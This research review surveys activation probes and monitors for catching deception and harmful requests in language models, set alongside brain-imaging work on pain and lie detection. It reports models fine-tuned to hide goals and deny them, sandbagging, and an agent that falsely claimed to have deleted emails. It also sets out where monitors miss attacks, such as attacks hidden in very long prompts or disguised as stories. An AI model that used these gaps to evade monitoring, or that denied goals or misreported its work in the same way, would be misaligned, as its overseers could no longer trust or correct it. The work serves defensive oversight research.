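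Real refusal directions often both predict and control refusal. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, used one refusal direction in each of two models. The direction predicted which of these messages the model would refuse, with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.93. Removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 12% in one model and from 87% to 2% in the other, while removing a random direction changed little. But problematic replies to the people in distress became more common in five of six comparisons, so controlling whether a model refuses isn't enough to control the quality of its answers.

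The difference between detecting a concept and steering behaviour is clearer for deception and truth. Ying and colleagues' general truth direction was an excellent detector but made steering slightly worse. Ablating the direction for one kind of misalignment increased the misbehaviour that direction was supposed to explain.

A monitor only detects the behaviour and never changes the activations, so a by-product like *echo* is enough as long as it accompanies every case. But the behaviour does not depend on the by-product. Further training could remove the echo and leave the refusals as they were, whereas removing the signal would also stop the refusals.

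Causal tests are therefore useful to a monitor's developer mainly as evidence about untested cases. Adding a direction and seeing the behaviour appear gives little evidence of this kind, since the model may have other ways to produce the behaviour. Removing the direction is more informative, because if the behaviour stops and the model otherwise works normally, the tested cases probably all depended on that direction. The result still covers only the kinds of case in the test. Joad and colleagues, for example, found that refusals of incomplete and unanswerable requests continued after the safety direction was removed.

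A deception direction passes this test only if removing it makes the model tell the truth. In *Rift*, subtracting the lying direction never made the model truthful, even though probes could detect the lies.

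## What brain research found about pain, emotion and lying

Neuroscientists trained classifiers to read mental states from brain activity years before anyone trained a probe on a language model, and the methods are very similar. A *functional MRI* (fMRI) scanner divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, or *voxels*, and measures the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity in each one. The resulting image is a list of numbers, which a linear classifier scores just as a linear probe scores an activation.

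### Degeneracy

Biologists use the term *degeneracy* for something close to multiple realization. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally (2001) called biological systems degenerate when structurally different parts can do the same job. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* gives the genetic code as the classic example, because several three-letter codons can encode one amino acid. GCU, GCC, GCA and GCG, for instance, all encode alanine. Neural circuits can be degenerate too. Two simulated networks in Eve Marder's work produce the same firing pattern with completely different ion channels and synapses, and recordings from real animals show the same rhythm despite differences in structure.

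In biology, a redundant system has several identical parts with identical functions, while a degenerate system has different parts whose functions often overlap only partly (*Degeneracy*). In the sense relevant to monitoring, realizers are redundant if they are present at the same time, however much they differ.

Degenerate parts can therefore be either alternative or redundant realizers. Codons are alternatives because each position in a gene has only one, so someone who looked for alanine by searching only for GCU would miss its other three codons. Sight and hearing are redundant when a pedestrian both sees and hears a car coming, and monitoring either would be enough to detect that the pedestrian had noticed it. We can't tell which case applies just from knowing that a brain or a model is degenerate.

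### A signature for pain

The best-known search for a single pattern is *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (Wager, Atlas and colleagues, 2013). In four studies, the researchers applied heat to the left forearms of 114 healthy people. In the first study, they trained a classifier to predict how much pain people reported. For people left out of the training, its predictions were off by an average of about one point on a nine-point scale.

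They then applied the same weights to the other three groups. The table shows how often painful heat scored above a threshold and how often the comparison scored below it. In the forced-choice test, the classifier had to pick the more painful of two conditions from the same person's scans.

| Study | People | Painful heat compared with | Pain above threshold | Comparison below threshold | Forced choice correct |
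|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Warmth | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 2 | 33 | Warmth | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| 3 | 40 | Warmth | 85% | 78% | 93% |
| 3 | 40 | Photo of an ex-partner | 85% | 73% | 95% |
| 4 | 21 | Warmth, before a painkiller | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The second study used a more powerful scanner, so Wager and colleagues had to set a new threshold. The third and fourth studies used the threshold from the first, and accuracy fell. As with probes, comparing two scans can remain more accurate than testing each one against a fixed threshold. The classifier ranked the heat scan above the photo scan 95% of the time, but 27% of the photo scans still crossed the threshold for pain.

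The people in the third study had recently been through a breakup and still felt rejected. An earlier analysis of the same scans, by Ethan Kross, Wager and others, had concluded that rejection and physical pain share representations, because both activate many of the same regions. Wager and colleagues found that the pattern of activity *within* those regions differed. Using the pattern in just one region at a time, they could still distinguish heat from warmth or from the photo about 78% of the time. So whether two states had the same realizer depended on how finely the researchers described the brain, as Bechtel and Mundale would have expected.

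In the fourth study, the painkiller remifentanil cut the signature's response by 53%, whether or not people knew they were receiving it. This is good evidence that the signature tracks something closely related to pain. But it isn't specific to pain, because in the second study it also distinguished strong from mild warmth when neither hurt.

Wager and colleagues caution that pain in the internal organs and pain from disease may need their own signatures, and that a low signature score can't rule out pain with an unusual neural basis. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* later found that the signature can miss changes even in heat pain. Volunteers changed how they thought about the heat to make it feel more or less painful. Their ratings changed, but the signature's response did not. The effect instead went through connections between two other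 brain areas, the nucleus accumbens and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

The signature and others like it also failed to predict people's facial expressions of pain. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* reports that predicting them required training a separate pattern, which overlapped little or not at all with the existing ones. These results might mean that pain has several realizers. But rating pain also involves judgment, and grimacing is partly communication, so the additional patterns may reflect those processes rather than the pain itself.

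### General and specific patterns of negative feeling

A team including Wager later looked for general and specific patterns in the same people. They gave 55 volunteers painful heat, painful pressure, unpleasant sounds and unpleasant pictures, each at four intensities. After each one, the volunteers rated how much they wanted to avoid it in future. The team fitted five patterns together, one for all the stimuli and one for each type, and tested them on new groups. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

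| Stimulus | General pattern, first group | General pattern, new groups | Specific pattern, first group | Specific pattern, new groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Heat | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Knife on a bottle | 0.31 | 0.33 and 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.44 and 0.42 |
| Pictures | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Crying, gunshots and similar sounds | – | −0.07 | – | −0.01 |

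The general pattern worked for most types and did not respond to pleasant pictures, so it wasn't just a measure of excitement. The specific patterns lay mostly in sensory pathways, such as the visual cortex for pictures. They were generally poor at predicting ratings of other types, partly because the team trained each one to give those types a score of zero. The pressure pattern later predicted ratings of heat and sound too, in one new group.

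The last row is the most relevant to monitoring. The sound pattern and the general pattern both failed for sounds that are upsetting because of what they mean, although the sound pattern worked for a noise that is unpleasant in itself. Four types of stimulus were too few to produce a pattern that covers everything unpleasant, or even every unpleasant sound.

The team concluded that accurate prediction requires both kinds of pattern. The general pattern alone explained 21% to 34% of the variation in ratings, the specific pattern alone explained 23% to 34%, and the two combined explained 68% to 86%. But these figures seem to come from only four averaged ratings per person for each type, one for each intensity. Two predictors unrelated to the ratings would explain, on average, two-thirds of the variation among four numbers, with a third unique to each. The percentages therefore add little to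 the tests on new people, which are better evidence that both kinds of pattern exist.

Researchers who train a classifier on one type of stimulus can easily miss a pattern shared across types. Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015), in *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, trained a classifier on 121 people's responses to unpleasant pictures. It distinguished strong from weak negative emotion with 93.5% accuracy but did not respond to physical pain. Taken alone, this result would suggest that pain and negative emotion have nothing in common in the brain. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes trained on one domain can similarly miss a direction shared across domains.

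### Whether each emotion has a pattern

Some psychologists think fear, anger and a few other emotions are basic, each with its own neural process. Others, such as Lisa Feldman Barrett, think these are categories that people construct, and that instances of fear may share no brain state.

*Distributed affective space represents multiple emotion categories across the human brain* reports evidence that emotions have consistent patterns of brain activity. Volunteers in a scanner used guided imagery to bring on 14 emotions, including fear, anger, shame and gratitude, and a classifier could reliably recognize 12 of them from the scans. Each emotion involved many brain areas, which supports distributed patterns rather than a fear centre or an anger centre.

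However, a 2012 meta-analysis by Kristen Lindquist, Wager, Barrett and others found little evidence that any emotion consistently activates a brain region that other emotions don't. The two results are compatible, because emotions could activate the same regions in different patterns, as heat and rejection do.

Barrett replies that a pattern which identifies an emotion is a statistical summary that no single instance has to match. Her objection is reasonable, because a classifier for fear could combine several kinds of fear, just as one direction can detect two different kinds of lie. People also picture different things when they imagine a frightening scene and a grateful one, so the classifier may partly be recognizing the scenes rather than the emotions. To settle the matter, researchers would have to train the classifier on fear caused in some ways and test it on fear caused in very different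 ways.

For the picture signature, Chang and colleagues found that no single brain system was necessary or sufficient to predict how bad people felt. This suggests that the information is redundant across systems, as with Ying and colleagues' truth directions, but not that the brain could still produce the feeling if it lost any one of those systems.

### Looking for lies

Brain-based lie detection attracted commercial and legal interest early on. Between 2010 and 2014, lawyers tried at least three times to introduce it as evidence in US courts. The evidence that lying has a single pattern of brain activity was already weak by then.

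*Neural correlates of different types of deception* (Ganis, Kosslyn and colleagues, 2003) compared rehearsed lies that fitted a memorized story with isolated lies made up on the spot. The rehearsed lies produced more activity in the right anterior frontal cortex, and the spontaneous ones produced more in the anterior cingulate and visual cortex. Both kinds produced more activity than telling the truth in several other areas, including the anterior prefrontal cortex on both sides. The experiment therefore found both shared and specific activity, but it compared group averages, which doesn't show that anyone could use the shared areas to recognize a particular lie.

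In *The Neural Correlates of Identity Faking and Concealment*, Ding, Du and colleagues (2012) also found that different brain areas were engaged when people responded to a series of names while hiding their identity than when they did so while pretending to be someone else. In *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, people lied about a mock theft, and lying raised activity in two brain areas only when they believed a lie detector was switched on. A classifier trained on people who expect to face a detector could therefore learn to rely on activity that is absent when they think nobody is checking.

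Lying also usually takes more effort than telling the truth, so a lie detector may be detecting effort rather than deception. *Detecting spontaneous deception in the brain* (Feng, Hung and Hsieh, 2022) controlled for this by making telling the truth as difficult as lying. Classifiers trained on instructed lies still detected spontaneous ones at above-chance rates in two brain areas. This is encouraging and resembles the transfer between instructed and spontaneous deception in Luikham's language model, but above-chance accuracy can be only slightly better than guessing.

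### Lies and selfish choices

Lee, Niu and colleagues (*Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, 2024) tested another possible confound, selfishness. Their 33 participants played two games with the same payoffs. One option might give the participant $10 and a partner $7, and the other the reverse. Only the participant could see the amounts, but the partner chose, relying on a message from the participant.

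In the deception game, the message was a claim such as "Option A will earn you more money than B", which could be false. In the control game, it was a preference, such as "I prefer that you choose option A", so recommending the selfish option required a lie only in the deception game. Participants recommended it 54.6% of the time in the deception game and 61.9% in the control game, so at least some of them seem to have minded lying.

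Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on the deception game. Given each person's average scan for lies and average scan for truths, it identified which was which 78.8% of the time. On single choices, which are noisier without averaging, its AUC was only 56.6%. In the control game, where nobody lied, the same classifier distinguished selfish from generous choices almost as well, with 69.7% accuracy on averages and an AUC of 55.4% on single choices. Neither figure differed significantly from its performance on lies. The classifier did no better than chance at distinguishing lies from honest selfish choices.

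To remove the confound, they adjusted the classifier's weights, *w*. They first measured how strongly each voxel's activity went with selfish choices in the control game, which gives a second list of numbers, *c*. The new weights are

*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w* − *γ* × (*c*·*w* / *c*·*c*) × *c*

where *γ* sets how much of the selfishness signal to remove. Lee and colleagues chose it so that the score would no longer predict selfish choices in people left out of the training.

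Suppose there are only two voxels, with *w* = (3, 1), *c* = (1, 1) and *γ* = 1. Then *c*·*w* is 4 and *c*·*c* is 2, so the new weights are (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). An honest selfish choice that raises both voxels by 1 used to add 4 to the score and now adds nothing. A lie that raises them by 3 and 1 used to add 10 and now adds 2. Removing the confound has also removed much of the signal. If the two voxels are equally noisy, lies now stand out less than half as clearly as before.

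In the real data, the adjusted classifier separated lies from truths almost as well as before, with an AUC of 56.0%, and its correlation with selfish choices fell to about zero. It could also distinguish lies from honest selfish choices with an AUC of 53.3%, which is statistically better than chance but useless for judging any particular statement. Lee and colleagues point out that only the deception game required people to consider whether a message was true, so the classifier may be detecting that rather than deception.

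They also tried the simpler remedy of adding choices from the control game to the training data as examples of truth, but the resulting classifier still couldn't distinguish lies from selfish choices. A classifier that learns to score lies highest can still score honest selfish choices above generous ones.

### What carries over to language models

The control game would be easy to adapt. A matched control for the insider-trading test would have the model make the same illegal trade for the same profit and then admit it. A deception probe that scored the admission as highly as the concealment would be detecting misconduct. Researchers could also apply the weight correction to a probe, since it uses only the probe's weights and a set of control examples. But the correction removes only the confounds that someone has thought to test.

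Brain research also supports the view that general and specific patterns exist together, and its failures show the risk of testing too narrowly. The pain signature did well in four studies of heat but did not detect the change when people altered their pain by thinking about it. Tests that varied only the temperature would have given no reason to expect this.

The low accuracy of brain-based lie detection is much weaker evidence about the accuracy of probes, because brain scans are coarse, blood flow lags behind neural activity by seconds, and people move and get bored. With a language model, researchers can record every number in an activation and rerun a conversation with one word changed. They can also remove a single direction to see what happens, whereas the opioid remifentanil affects much of the nervous system at once.

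Brain researchers have better labels than researchers who study language models. Lee and colleagues knew which messages were lies because participants could see the payoffs and chose what to send, and people in pain can usually say how much it hurts. Smith and colleagues found hardly any labels as clear for strategic deception in language models.

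## One broad detector or several narrow ones

In the experiments on unpleasant experiences, a general brain pattern and several specific ones all helped to predict people's ratings. A developer who finds a similar mixture in a language model still has to combine several scores into one alarm. How the developer combines them affects which lies the alarm catches and how often it fires on honest replies.

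### Adding scores and combining alarms

The simplest way to combine linear probes is to add their scores, perhaps giving some more weight than others. If the probes read the same activation, the result is just another linear probe. For any weights *p* and *q*,

*p*(*w*<sub>A</sub>·*h* + *b*<sub>A</sub>) + *q*(*w*<sub>B</sub>·*h* + *b*<sub>B</sub>) = (*p* *w*<sub>A</sub> + *q* *w*<sub>B</sub>)·*h* + (*p* *b*<sub>A</sub> + *q* *b*<sub>B</sub>)

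The right-hand side has one list of weights and one constant. Adding detector A's direction, (2, 1), to detector B's, (−1, 3), gives the single direction (1, 4). A developer could add up a hundred probes on one layer and still have a single-direction monitor.

An alarm that fires when any of several probes passes its threshold can separate lies from honest replies in cases where a single direction with one threshold cannot. Suppose honest replies are at (1, 1), one kind of lie is at (3, 1) and another is at (−1, 1). The honest replies are halfway between the two kinds of lie, so their score along any direction is the average of the lies' scores, and no direction can score both kinds of lie above them. Two probes can catch both kinds if one fires when the first coordinate is above 2 and the other fires when it is below 0.

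This would explain Moustafa and colleagues' reversed scores if the model represented a false denial as the opposite of a fabrication. But exact opposites are unlikely in a space of thousands of dimensions. If both kinds of lie also changed some other feature in the same way, a detector using that feature's direction would catch both.

A single nonlinear probe can replace both detectors. If *x* is the first number, the score max(0, *x* − 2) + max(0, −*x*) is 0 for the honest reply and 1 for each lie. An *MLP*, a small neural network, computes its score from many terms like these, so one broad detector may contain the equivalent of a family of narrow ones. The practical difference is that the developer of a family chooses the types and trains a probe for each, whereas training an MLP divides the cases in whatever way fits the data.

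### What each extra detector costs

Each detector in a family can raise its own false alarms. Suppose five detectors each fire independently on 1% of harmless replies. The chance that none of them fires on a given harmless reply is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, so about 4.9% of harmless replies trigger an alarm. To keep the total near 1%, the developer has to set each detector to fire on only about 0.2% of them.

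A stricter threshold also misses more lies. The last column below assumes that a detector catches 80% of its own type of lie at a 1% false-positive rate, and that scores follow bell curves with the same spread. It doesn't count lies that other detectors in the family happen to catch.

| Detectors | Total false positives at 1% each | Rate allowed for each if the total is 1% | Lies of its own type each then catches |
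|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 80% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.20% | 61% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 0.06% | 48% |
| 28 | 24.5% | 0.04% | 41% |

By this calculation, one general detector that catches 61% of every type does about as well as five specialists that would each catch 80% if used alone.

Detectors trained in similar ways tend to fire on the same harmless replies, such as fiction, so assuming independence can misstate their total false-positive rate. For five detectors with a 1% rate each, the total ranges from 1% if they always fire together to 5% if they never do. If each detector's 1% consists of 0.8% that all five share and 0.2% that it alone flags, the total is 0.8% + 5 × 0.2%, or 1.8%. Dividing the target rate by the number of detectors keeps the total within the target however much they overlap, but is often stricter than necessary.

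But detectors that raise the same false alarms probably also miss the same lies. Five detectors that each catch half of an unfamiliar kind of lie would together catch 97% if their misses were independent, but only 50% if they all missed the same lies. Six of Natarajan and colleagues' type-specific probes had scores that correlated at 0.84 or more, so combining those six would add few false alarms but also little coverage.

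*AgentDecept* gives a real example of this drawback. It tests AI agents on everyday tasks under pressure, such as a conflicting order from a manager or a limit on searches. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota, deleted no emails, and told the user that it had deleted every one that qualified. The researchers trained separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem). They compared the falsification probe with an alarm that fires when any of the three probes passes its threshold.

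| False-positive rate per harmless turn | Falsified reports caught by the falsification probe | All deceptive reports caught by the combined alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 7 of 39 (17.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 14 of 39 (35.9%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 29 of 39 (74.4%) |

The combined alarm had only two more cases to find, but at the 2% setting it caught seven fewer. Adding probes at unchanged thresholds can't reduce catches, so the thresholds must have become stricter to offset the extra false alarms.

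The test included only two deceptive reports that weren't falsifications, so it couldn't show much benefit from the other two probes, which were also trained mostly on invented dialogues. The false-positive rates are per turn, while the catches are counted per run. Runs averaged 16 turns, so a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of harmless runs if false alarms were independent across turns. The probes used the activations of a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts from Gemini, so they may show that a model reading a false report can recognize it, but not what Gemini represented when it wrote one.

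### Choosing a detector by context

A monitor can keep false alarms from adding up by running only the detector that suits the conversation. If each of five detectors fires on 1% of harmless replies and only one runs, the overall false alarm rate is still 1%.

The risk is that the monitor runs the wrong detector. Suppose the right detector catches 80% of lies, the wrong one catches 10%, and the monitor chooses correctly 90% of the time. It then catches 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10%, or 73%. Five detectors running together catch 61%, so the monitor does better as long as it chooses correctly more than about 73% of the time. But even a monitor that always chose correctly would miss most lies if its detectors were weak. Natarajan and colleagues' best type-specific probes had an average AUC of 0.797. If scores follow bell curves, a detector with that AUC would catch only about 12% of lies at a false-positive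 rate of 1%.

The choice is most reliable when it depends on something the operator already knows, such as who wrote the text. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, use one probe with different thresholds for users' requests and the model's output, because harmless examples of the two tend to get different scores. They set each threshold separately on harmless text, then shift both by the same amount until the alarm flags no more than a chosen share of complete harmless sessions. This measures the combined false-positive rate directly, so they don't have to estimate how much the errors overlap.

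A monitor can also select a detector based on how certain the probe is. Kramár and colleagues describe a *cascade* with two thresholds. It accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a separate language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, though these estimates had large uncertainty.

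Having a second model review the alarms makes it much more practical to run several detectors. Five detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, would send 4.9% of harmless replies for review. If the reviewing model wrongly upheld one in ten of these alarms, only about 0.5% of harmless replies would end up flagged, and every detector could keep its looser threshold. But a reviewer that reads only the text can't confirm a lie that leaves no sign in it, and probes are most useful for catching those lies.

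### Reading more of the conversation

A detector can also fail because it averages over too much text, and adding another direction wouldn't fix that. In Kramár and colleagues' tests on cyber-attack requests, a linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks hidden in very long prompts.

Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score +8, and every other token scores −0.5. In a 500-token prompt, the average is +0.35, which is above a threshold of zero. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is about −0.5, almost exactly what it would be without the request.

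The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as its score. In the example, that score is +8 however long the prompt is. The probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, although the researchers had trained it only on shorter text. The model evidently represented harmful requests in much the same way in long prompts as in short ones, though someone who saw only the linear probe's failure might have concluded otherwise.

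Taking the highest score can raise false alarms, just as adding detectors can, because every window is another chance for one. One design that used the single highest token for each of 20 learned scores missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. No design was best at everything. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. A linear probe with a running average missed 14% of these but flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

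Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI use a *recurrent* probe, which updates a small memory at every token, so each score reflects both the current token and what came before. They trained it on about a million labelled, mostly harmless passages from conversations with AI agents. With thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test. A text monitor using Kimi K3 caught 72.7%.

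The comparison favours the probe somewhat. A language model produced the labels by answering a long series of policy questions, and the researchers excluded passages it couldn't classify, whereas they called Kimi K3 only once per passage. On isolated requests, which don't require memory, the text monitors did better at low false-alarm rates. The recurrent probe also needed a lot of data to gain its advantage, and with 10,000 labelled passages it was about as good as an MLP that scored each token separately.

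These results concern requests for help with cyber attacks, where the harm is usually visible in the text. They show how a detector should process long conversations, but provide little evidence about whether one detector can cover every kind of lie.

### One detector trained on many kinds of falsehood

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to build such a detector at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. The Deception Team at FAR.AI (2026) had given the reasoning for it in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, arguing that to deceive flexibly, a model probably needs a consistent internal representation of the truth it is hiding. The team considers it an open question whether probes trained on one kind of data work on another, and thinks answering it will take much larger and more varied datasets.

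FIBS, the dataset that followed, contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, with 152,980 of the transcripts available for training the probes. All the labels concern falsehoods told knowingly, and in nearly all the training examples, the falsehood contradicts something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. This lets researchers reuse the labels for any competent model without first finding out what it believes.

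About three-quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", to a conversation from an existing dataset. The first answer and the answer to the follow-up can each be honest or deceptive, in any combination. Another 18% come from models playing deception games, lying under pressure or continuing a conversation in which the assistant has behaved badly. The rest cover special cases, such as false reports about what a software tool returned. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. But most of the situations are artificial, and few transcripts include a model's written reasoning.

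They trained four kinds of probe on activations from six layers. The results below are for Kimi K3, on detecting when an AI agent is working on a hidden side task.

| Probe | How it works | Adjustable numbers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | One direction per layer at the last token; averages the six results | 43,000 | 0.89 |
| MLP ensemble | One small network per layer at the last token; averages the six results | 11.0 million | 0.94 |
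| Early-fusion covariance (EFC) | Joins the layers at each token, then measures averages and joint variation over the last two turns | 5.5 million | 0.98 |
| Axial | A small network that passes information between tokens and between layers over the last two turns | 8.1 million | 0.98 |

The linear ensemble squeezes each layer's score to between 0 and 1 before averaging, which stops an extreme score in one layer from dominating. Because of this step, the ensemble isn't quite a single direction, even if we join the six layers' activations into one vector.

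EFC had half as many parameters as the MLP ensemble but did better, so size doesn't explain its advantage. The advantage probably comes from reading the layers together or from reading more tokens. But the four designs differed much less on the other large models, so it isn't clear how often this extra information matters.

On the three largest models, Hollinsworth and colleagues increased the training set from about 3,000 transcripts to the full 153,000, and performance kept improving throughout. Every subset drew equally from all 28 families, so this experiment shows the benefit of more examples rather than more kinds of lie.

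The best probes slightly outperformed the strongest text monitors that didn't read the agent's reasoning, with AUROCs of 0.987 against 0.977 on one set of agent tasks and 0.980 against 0.976 on another. The gap was wider at a strict threshold with a 1% false-positive rate, where EFC flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of a large Qwen model's sabotage steps than a Kimi K3 monitor did. For both probes and text monitors, the researchers set these thresholds using the harmless steps in the test itself, which a developer couldn't do before deployment.

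The detector is also less general in use than its training suggests. For the second set of tasks, which had longer episodes, its question had to be specifically whether the agent had worked towards a "hidden side task", because vaguer questions raised too many false alarms. The operator therefore still has to know roughly what to look for, although rewording a question is much easier than training another probe.

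### Denials of a hidden goal

Lies that nobody could identify from the transcript are a harder test for detectors. To run this test, Cooney and colleagues built 13 models by fine-tuning two versions of Qwen to hide seven kinds of behaviour, such as inventing academic citations about AI safety. One type of model learned that its user was a woman. It used the feminine form when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

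Many earlier models trained to lie may not have believed the opposite of what they said. Cooney and colleagues therefore kept only the lies in which the model's written reasoning showed that it believed otherwise. For some of the models, they also checked that the belief affected behavior on unfamiliar tasks.

They tested the type of probe used by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and a new one called Did-You-Lie. The new probe reads the model's activation while the model answers yes or no to "did you lie in the last message?" They trained it on lies about which country a city is in. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

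| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, fine-tuned models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' type | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Both probes still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often, so part of the failure came from the thresholds, which the researchers had set using ordinary replies. The two probes also seem to have failed for different reasons. When a prompt told an ordinary Qwen model to keep the user's gender secret, the first probe was already close to chance, while Did-You-Lie had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so Did-You-Lie's later drop is more likely to come from the fine-tuning than from the type of lie.

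Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven of these models and one of their own. They used the axial probe to distinguish a model's false denials of a goal it had from its true denials of a goal it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, a little above 0.8 for the two with a secret about gender, and only 0.63 for the one that deliberately does badly at maths. The last figure rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behaviour, which suggests that the model may not otherwise have represented itself as having the goal.

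This is much better than the earlier result, but the two tests differ in more than their probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed unclear cases using a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. They also report a baseline that needs no probe and instead compares how likely the model is to admit the lie with how likely it is to deny it after the question "Did you respond truthfully?" The baseline's median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the axial probe. The improvement may therefore come as much from the follow-up question as from the 153,000 training examples.

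The eighth model shows that a detector's performance can depend on context. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to recommend Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt said the user was an enterprise customer. With free-tier users it behaved like the original model. In both cases it denied having such a goal. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free-tier users, no more than random alarms would catch.

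The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free-tier users, one that "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, those denials aren't lies, and the probe was right not to flag them. But an auditor who questioned the model only as a free-tier user would still reach the wrong conclusion. The auditor would have to ask the question under every tier, since adding more lie detectors wouldn't help.

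### Kinds of lie nobody listed

A family of narrow detectors catches an unlisted kind of lie only if that lie sets off a detector built for something else. A broad detector might do better, but the evidence is mixed. Al Zami and colleagues' probes averaged 0.850 on a dataset left out of their training. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result.

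They collected lies from open models in 12 situations and fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had just lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the types left out, barely better than asking a model that had not been fine-tuned. Combining more datasets did not help. Whether the training carried over to a new type of lie depended on its surface similarity to the lies in the training data. For example, training on one kind of lie in which a model denies having an ability helped with deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

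These detectors were whole fine-tuned models rather than probes, and their labels were unreliable, since about a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information. Some of the models may also have lacked access to the reasons for their answers, in which case training could not have taught them to report those reasons. Even so, the result suggests that a larger and more varied dataset doesn't automatically produce a general detector. FIBS is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because its follow-up questions turn unfamiliar behaviour into a familiar yes-or-no denial.

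Pooling data can also introduce new shortcuts. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained detectors on numerical summaries of text to recognize sandbagging. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the test mixed replies from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive replies came from the same model, because they had learned to recognize which model wrote the text. To prevent a similar shortcut in FIBS, where a model generated its own lies, the researchers also added replies it hadn't written, so that detectors couldn't identify lies by authorship alone.

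Another approach is to limit what a probe can learn. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged each character's activations and found the three directions along which the characters differed most. Then they trained probes using only each reply's position along those three directions.

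A probe like this is a weighted sum of three linear scores, so it is still a single direction in the full space. But training adjusts only the three weights, which keeps the probe from using most of the accidental features of a dataset. The restricted probes transferred better than ordinary ones between most pairs of datasets, although some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. Adding flattering and blunt characters to the set produced directions that helped with both deception and sycophancy.

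The gains were largest where ordinary probes transferred worst, so poor transfer between those datasets was at least partly a training problem. Sycophancy datasets still fell into two groups, and ordinary probes did well within each group but badly across them. The models were small, so the method needs testing on larger ones. Several test sets also had 40 or fewer examples, and the researchers chose the characters by hand after trying other sets.

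### After the model changes

Developers also have to keep a detector working when they update the model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small models, then tested the unchanged probes after 12 kinds of update to the models. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe.

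Storing the model's weights less precisely to save memory did little damage to the probes. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases for any type of compression, and never fell below 0.70. Fine-tuning did much more damage. Depending on the method, 43% to 54% of probes lost at least 0.05, and 13.75% ended up below 0.70. Probes for personal information had large drops in AUROC in 57% of all cases, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from harmless lookalikes.

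In most cases the information was still there but had moved. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered nearly all of the lost performance. The old probes could also be repaired without labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, counting a case as repaired if the probe recovered at least half of the loss or scored above 0.70 again.

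One map works for every probe on a layer, so repairing a family of probes needn't take more work than repairing a single probe. Checking the family does take more work, because the developer needs labelled examples for each type. A failed probe is also easy to overlook while the others keep raising alarms. Duan didn't test deception probes or nonlinear ones, so it isn't known how quickly a detector like the axial probe goes out of date. Cooney and colleagues trained new probes for each fine-tuned model, so outdated probes don't explain their negative result.

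### When to use which design

A single direction is the best choice when there are few labelled examples, the inputs are short, and the cases in deployment will resemble those in the tests. It also works well as the first stage of a cascade, where a second model can correct its false alarms. If a single direction fails, the developer should first check how it averages over tokens and which other features its training data failed to separate from deception. Either problem would carry over to a family of directions built the same way.

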